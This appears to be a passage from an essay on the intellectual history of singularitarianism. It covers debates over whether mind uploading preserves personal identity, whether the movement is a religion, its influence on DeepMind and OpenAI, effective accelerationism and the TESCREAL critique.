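| A person is a biological brain | Survives if the brain stays in place | Dies at some point | Dies |
| A person needs continuing mental hardware (Weber) | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| A person is a chain of connected mental states | Survives unless the mind changes too abruptly | Survives | Survives |
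| Consciousness can branch (Cerullo) | Survives | Survives | Survives, in every copy |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | Keeps what matters | Keeps what matters | Keeps what matters |

The last four rows assume that the artificial parts support consciousness. If Searle is right, an implant that handles only movement or arithmetic might do no harm, but a complete replacement would leave no conscious person to survive. The table also shows why gradual replacement appeals to so many people: only those who identify a person with a biological brain have to reject it on grounds of identity.

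### Schneider on merging

The philosopher Susan Schneider applied these theories to merging with AI in her book *Artificial You* (2019). An extract published in *Nautilus*, *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), discusses a novel in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. When the scan ends, the android is free of the disease, but Sullivan is horrified to find himself still lying in the machine with his tumour.

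Schneider concludes that sharing a pattern cannot make two beings the same person. She suggests that a person may also have to follow a continuous path through space and time, which the android does not. This condition rules out surviving a scan, but not surviving the replacement of neurons inside a living head. Her case against gradual merger therefore depends on two other risks, that chips cannot support consciousness and that a long series of enhancements would turn someone into a different person.

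Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years. They argue that customers need to know their essential properties, the ones they must have to exist, and that knowingly giving one up would be "tantamount to suicide". Because philosophers disagree about what those properties are, Turner and Schneider provisionally advise people to avoid implants that replace brain tissue and choose biological enhancements instead.

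Schneider told TNW (2019) that a few brain chips would not have a dire impact, but that any limit, such as replacing 15% or 75% of the brain, seems arbitrary. Chalmers is less worried about gradual enhancement, as long as each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. Ordinary life gives his view some support, since a fifty-year-old shares few memories, beliefs or interests with the five-year-old they used to be, but hardly anyone thinks the child has died. However, Kurzweil's millionfold increase in intelligence would be a far greater change, and it would take about two decades.

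Turner and Schneider also reject the popular comparison of the mind to software. A program is abstract, like an equation, so it has no location and causes nothing by itself, whereas minds have thoughts at particular times and make bodies move. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater likewise argues that uploading could work only if minds were abstract objects, and that a person could then have many instances, just as a book can have many copies.

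A believer in uploading can reply that the mind is the process of running the program, rather than the program itself, and that this process is as physical as a brain. But running the same program on a second computer starts a second process, so Kurzweil's objection to the copy made in his sleep applies again. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts much of this. He thinks that uploading loses the individual (the "token") but saves the "type", much as a novel survives when one copy burns, and that this may be worth the loss. Someone might agree that the type survives and still want to survive as an individual.

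### Agar's wager

Agar tries to avoid settling any of this. He compares uploading to Pascal's wager, the argument that people unsure about God should bet on belief because the possible reward is infinite. A person who uploads is betting that Searle is wrong and computers can think. If they win, they gain a faster and longer-lasting mind, but if they lose, they die. A person who refuses lives either way and can still use medicine and modest implants. Agar argues that even someone who is 80% sure that computers can think should refuse, because a 20% chance of death is too high.

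His wager leaves out part of the danger. He considers an upload that is conscious and is the same person, and one that is not conscious, but he omits Chalmers's other possibility, a conscious upload that is somebody else. If someone is 80% sure that the upload would be conscious, and 80% sure that a conscious upload would be them, their estimated chance of surviving is only 64%.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 27% said that a person would survive uploading and 54% said that uploading would be death. Most of the others took neither side.

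Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that a risk of death does not by itself make a bet irrational, since almost everything people do might kill them. He also thinks that uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes. The philosopher John Danaher describes the rest of the exchange in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). Agar conceded that the risk has to be large enough to matter, then argued that it is, because equally well-informed people disagree about whether computers can think.

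Agar imagines an all-knowing being that offers a small sum of money to anyone whose philosophical beliefs are true and kills anyone whose beliefs are false. He is fairly sure of his own beliefs but would not take the bet. Danaher objects that this example merely repeats the wager. It also makes the prize tiny, while Agar's opponents dispute that the benefit of uploading is tiny.

Agar notes that most people prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because a million already buys most of what they want. He thinks that long life, good health and a somewhat better mind would likewise satisfy most human desires. A vastly greater intelligence might add little, and might even stop parents from caring about their children.

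### A bet for the dying

How good a bet uploading is depends mostly on how much life a person would lose if it failed. Suppose that a successful upload gives someone another 100 years, each as good as a year of their present life. If they judge by the average outcome, they should upload when their chance of surviving it is greater than the number of years they have left divided by 100. That chance must be above 80% for someone with 80 years left, 20% for someone with 20 years left, and 0.5% for a patient with six months to live.

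Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill, but he thinks there will be few such people, because he expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity before anyone can upload a brain. Danaher points out that this forecast does not help a person who is dying without such medicine and has to choose between the options that exist. However, if a treatment could keep them alive for a few more years, they might do better to take it and wait for the next treatment.

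The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth reverses the wager in *Killed by bad philosophy*. He imagines people a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents refused to preserve their brains for uploading. He has a point about people who are certain to die, since refusing cannot save them. But his essay treats the brain's wiring as the self, which Searle, Schneider and Agar dispute.

Preserving the brain just after death removes most of the risk, because the patient gives up only money and a conventional funeral. Chalmers notes that nobody knows whether freezing keeps enough information to rebuild a mind. If it does, future doctors might revive the brain and then replace it gradually, which he considers the safest way to upload.

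This possibility weakens the case for haste. Chalmers reports a widespread view that destructive scanning will probably come first, so people who rush to upload may get the method they are least likely to survive. A well-preserved brain could be stored for decades until a better method exists, so a delay in building AI would do its owner very little harm.

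## Is singularitarianism a faith, and has it shaped the AI industry?

Critics have compared singularitarianism to a religion since the 1990s, and its hope of waking up in a computer after the body dies resembles the Christian hope of resurrection. Some of these critics also blame it for the race to build AGI. The two charges need different evidence, because showing that a movement is religious doesn't show that it influenced an industry, or vice versa.

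### Apocalyptic AI

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three features in early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world: the writers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish texts such as 1 Enoch and 4 Ezra, and with Paul's letters and Revelation in the New Testament.

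| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil forces make good people suffer, and sin taints the body | The body limits the mind and then dies |
| What will end it | God, soon, by a fixed plan | Technological evolution, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of superhuman minds |
| The new body | A glorified, angelic body | Software that people can copy |
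| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them in enough detail to bring them back |

Some of singularitarianism's religious character is open. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written about the need for a new religion. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked members to send messages to friends or strangers at 8:45 p.m. (20:45) on the first of every month, in the belief that greater awareness would make the Singularity come sooner.

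Geraci also argues that Western writers inherited these hopes from Judaism and Christianity. He contrasts the West with Japan, where followers of Shinto see sacred power in natural and manmade things. Japanese factories sometimes had priests bless their first industrial robots, and Japanese popular science differed from Moravec's. This shows that religion can affect how people receive a technology, but it is weaker evidence about where the wish to live forever came from. That wish is much older and more widespread than the Book of Revelation. Chinese emperors, for example, sent expeditions to look for elixirs of immortality. The belief that history is about to end suddenly, and well, is a more distinctive inheritance from Judaism and Christianity.

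Whether singularitarianism is a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's, which describes religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but a debate about legal rights for apes might fit it too.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

The best-known version of the charge is a joke. Many evangelical Christians believe that God will lift the faithful up to heaven in the Rapture. According to the *Singularity* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Robin Hanson read the book and told the extropians in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (2000) that "people like us are clearly the bad guys". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later adapted the phrase for the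 title of a novel.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a more serious attack. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, describes a set of beliefs that he calls "cybernetic totalism":

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is either unreal or unimportant.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, explains all creativity and culture.
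5. Faster chips will improve the quality of software as well as its speed.
6. Computers will soon take control of matter and life, perhaps around 2020, and being human will become impossible or unrecognisable.

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, meaning a doctrine about the end of the world. He thought the idea of machine minds had become a belief system and was already doing harm because believers put up with bad software. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they did not need so that a simple credit-scoring program would rate them well. In his view, their foolish behavior made the program look clever.

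His main technical objection was to the fifth belief. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files. His new laptop was far faster but needed all night, because the number of files had grown and the work of indexing them had grown even faster. He saw no sign that anyone could write the software that would start an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil replied to Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, agreeing that subjective experience matters. Sandberg (2000), in *Re* on the extropian list, partly agreed with Lanier about the eschatology, admitting that there was a lot of "badly thought out fluff" and that he had written some of it.

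The software objection has become much less convincing. Programmers never learned to write a mind by hand, but they found they could train one, and AI now writes much of the code at leading companies. The point about credit scores has held up better, because people can defer too much to a good program as well as a bad one.

### Something people do

Yudkowsky tried to keep religion out of the movement from the start. His *Principles* define the Singularity as a natural event that people have to bring about. He wrote that the principles "surely are not articles of faith", and members could reject most of them without losing their status. He asked anyone with a religious motive to mention it at most once, and suggested that someone who wanted Armageddon should call themselves an Armageddonist.

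This is a real difference from the ancient writers Geraci describes, who expected God to act on a schedule that nobody could change. The difference is smaller for Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns makes the outcome look almost as certain as prophecy.

Yudkowsky's rule kept religion out of the engineering, but the same document retains much of religion's emotional appeal. Its principle of "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, holds out the possibility of endless growth for every human being, "life without bound, without end", though Yudkowsky accepts that this may be unattainable. He also describes how people who imagine a perfectly rational superintelligence start to reshape their own characters in its image, much as Christians try to imitate Christ.

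### Does the resemblance make it false?

*Is Everything A Religion?* (2015), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses how freely people call things religions. One of his examples, which *Is Rationalism a Religion* reprints, is a claim that environmentalism is a religion because it has sins (driving a car that burns too much petrol), taboos (genetically modified food), rituals (the weekly recycling) and an apocalypse (global warming). These similarities don't show whether the planet is getting warmer. *Is Rationalism a Religion* adds that calling a movement a religion lets people suggest that its members are dogmatic without having to show it.

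The comparison with religion carries some weight because of the track record of past prophecies. Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies* observes that no apocalyptic vision has come true so far, which is a reason to doubt the next one. If one in a thousand prophecies of a coming paradise is right, a believer who wants to raise the odds to even needs evidence that is about a thousand times as likely if the prophecy is true as if it is false.

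Moravec and Kurzweil answer that they have such evidence in machines that already exist and have been improving for decades. That answer is much stronger in late 2026 than when they gave it, but it supports the measurable parts of the forecast, such as machines overtaking people at mathematics. The progress of AI is hardly any evidence for the parts that most resemble heaven, namely that uploading preserves the person and that superintelligence will be kind.

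### Do forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

Researchers can test one version of the religion charge. If people believe in AI because they fear death, they should expect it to arrive just before their own deaths. Kevin Kelly, the critic of "thinkism", named this predicted pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this law with a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the forecaster would die and compare that year with the predicted date. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about nine would have done so by chance. They concluded that the law was false.

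AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also checks the same data for a correlation between age and predicted wait. The law implies that older people should predict shorter waits, because they have less time left. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. Such a date is close enough to seem relevant, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

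The test covers everyone who made a prediction, including people who had no wish to live forever, so it could miss a bias among singularitarians. Four of their best-known forecasts give a rough idea of whether that bias exists.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Age the forecaster would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1962) | Explosive progress in science in 1978 | 62 |
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 61 to 86 |
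| Yudkowsky (1996) | Infinite computing speed in 2021 | 42 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Human-level AI in 2029 | 81 |

Only Kurzweil's forecast fits the law well. In 1999, an American man of his age could expect to live until about 2026. He has kept the same date for more than a quarter of a century, while a forecaster who always predicted success in twenty years would have moved it. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and a young man like Yudkowsky might hope to save his grandparents rather than himself.

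### From the Summits to the AI companies

The movement's influence on industry began with the first Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute held at Stanford University in May 2006 with support from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all spoke, as did several sceptics. The Summit ran every year until 2012, when Singularity University took it over.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), they used the occasion to meet Thiel, whose fund became an early investor. Legg already had ties to singularitarianism. He has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* shaped his views on when AGI would arrive, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had given him a $10,000 prize for his work on machine superintelligence.

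Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed people who did not want one company to control AGI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public in a later lawsuit. Altman's reasoning resembled Vinge's argument that a ban would only let somebody else win. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, and several of its senior staff left to found Anthropic in 2021.

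In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. By then Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning against haste, but his warnings made AGI sound both possible and enormously important, and some readers concluded that they should build it themselves.

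Kurzweil took a more conventional route. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University at a NASA research park in California, with money from Google and others. Geraci reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first nine-week course. The university also ran ten-day courses for executives. In December 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. His team contributed to Gmail's suggested replies, but other Google researchers developed the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Kurzweil seems to have influenced AI much more by persuading people than through his technical work.

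Ordinary researchers were less affected. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of this kind. He recruited them through websites such as robots.net, so the figure may not apply to professionals.

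Singularitarian vocabulary persists among the AI industry's leaders. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Like Kurzweil, it describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. It also calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", an early stage of the loop Good described. Altman's version is gentle because people get used to each wonder and go on with their lives. The essay leaves out Vinge's unpredictable future and Yudkowsky's sudden leap, and this makes the Singularity easier to sell as a product.

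### Effective accelerationism

A louder movement for faster AI development appeared online in 2022. Its members called it effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI. The best-known founder of e/acc posted as "Beff Jezos". In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and was running a chip company called Extropic.

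The founders' case starts from thermodynamics rather than from human needs. It has four steps.

1. Total entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase.
2. Matter with a steady supply of energy can organise itself in ways that absorb and release more of it. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that this helps to explain life.
3. Intelligent civilisations are very good at finding and using energy, so the universe favours their growth.
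4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed that growth up.

The physics behind the first two steps is respectable. If a process increases total entropy by Δ*S*, it is e^(Δ*S*/*k*) times as likely as its exact reverse, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This is why eggs break and never reassemble. But the formula compares a process only with its own reverse, so it is no reason to think that a future full of intelligence is more likely than one without any. Processes without intelligence, such as forest fires, also release energy very quickly.

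The last step fails even if the third is true. Rocks tend to roll downhill, but nobody has a duty to push them. The argument also fits awkwardly with the aim of Verdon's company, Extropic, to make chips that use far less energy per calculation. He can reply that people would then do many more calculations, but that would mean he values the calculations rather than the heat.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the movement money and respectability. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) names Beff Jezos and Kurzweil among its "patron saints" and calls for deliberate acceleration to fulfil the law of accelerating returns. Andreessen makes the harshest version of the old argument that people will die if AI is slowed, calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He does not weigh these deaths against any chance that AI kills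 people, and he lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies.

The early singularitarians relied on a project. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan called for a nonprofit and a single seed AI. Andreessen relies instead on competition between companies. He cites William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society. That is a good argument for ordinary inventions, but it does not cover a product that could harm people who never bought it.

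The manifesto also proposes to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply that by 1,000. The average American uses about 9 kilowatts. If eight billion people each used a thousand times that, the total would be roughly 7.5 × 10^16 watts, about 60% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, enough to warm the planet by about 30°C unless people moved most of the machines into space.

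Hostility to regulation has older roots, since the extropians were libertarians and Yudkowsky once opposed suppressing any technology, but the organised political funding is new. In 2024, entrepreneurs and technologists started a lobbying group in Washington, Alliance for the Future, to oppose what they saw as panic about AI. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. That December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

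Accelerationists therefore began 2026 with a sympathetic White House and plenty of money for the midterm elections, but without the support of the whole industry. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safety rules, and by the autumn Amodei was asking for a law to slow the most advanced AI development.

### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics think the opponents in this dispute share deeper beliefs. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres group seven movements under one label: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading new kinds of minds through space. Rationalism is the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

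They argue that these movements drive much of the effort to build AGI and take their values from early twentieth-century eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, the old racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the resulting AI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while its makers talk about benefiting humanity.

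An idea's origins do not show that it is wrong today. Eugenicists sterilised people by force, while most transhumanists want adults to choose their own enhancements. But critics can also point to a message Bostrom sent to the extropian list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023, claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. A movement that ranks minds by intelligence has particular reason to watch for this kind of prejudice.

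Gebru and Torres's practical argument does not depend on the history. They argue that engineers test a bridge or a medicine against a defined purpose, and that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no such purpose. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. A singularitarian could accept this point about testing and still think general intelligence is worth pursuing, but would have to explain how to make it safe.

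Torres also applies the label to people who oppose rushing to build superintelligence. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually and object only to building it now. MIRI did write in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Torres expects humanity to disappear either way, because a machine that escapes control would kill everyone and a controlled one would help create the "posthumans" who replace humanity.

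### More everything, forever

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among Silicon Valley's richest people. In his account, it turns every problem into a technical one, justifies endless growth, which suits people who own growing companies, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. Becker also argues that much of the promised future, such as large settlements on Mars, conflicts with what scientists know. The waste heat calculation illustrates the kind of limit he has in mind.

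Becker has since argued in *The Atlantic* that people who predict doom serve the same interests as people who predict utopia, as Religion News Service reports. OpenAI's history partly supports him, because its founders' fear of AGI led them to start a company to build it. But the claim is hard to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign for a worldwide ban, because the ban would take away most of what investors in the leading AI companies are paying for.

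### One label for opponents

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label has some basis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence should spread to the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But people who share premises can still reach different conclusions, and Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the label's seven beliefs as if they held them all.

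The label is little use for telling how fast someone wants to develop AGI. Andreessen wants to go as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky wants a global ban. Torres wants a permanent ban, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. Torres can fairly answer that the label describes the future people want, and DAIR quotes Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of that future. Someone who dislikes it has a reason to oppose both groups, but a government deciding what to do next year has to choose between them.

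Brennan also notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. In its summary of the TESCREAL paper, Globaia similarly says the claim concerns the ideas behind the race to AGI, not the beliefs of every engineer.

Money explains much of that race. The ideas were all in print by 2005, yet the Singularity Institute remained tiny, and large investment came only after neural networks began producing results companies could sell. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, then set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI, for their contract, as a system that could earn about $100 billion in profits.

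Profit explains the industry's beginnings less well. In 2010, a company trying to build AGI had no product, no customers and little respect from other scientists, so an investor who cared only about returns had many safer choices. Some of DeepMind's first money came from people who already took the Singularity seriously. Without them, companies would probably still have built large language models, because translation, search and advertising gave them good reasons to, but they might have done so later and without stating AGI as their goal.
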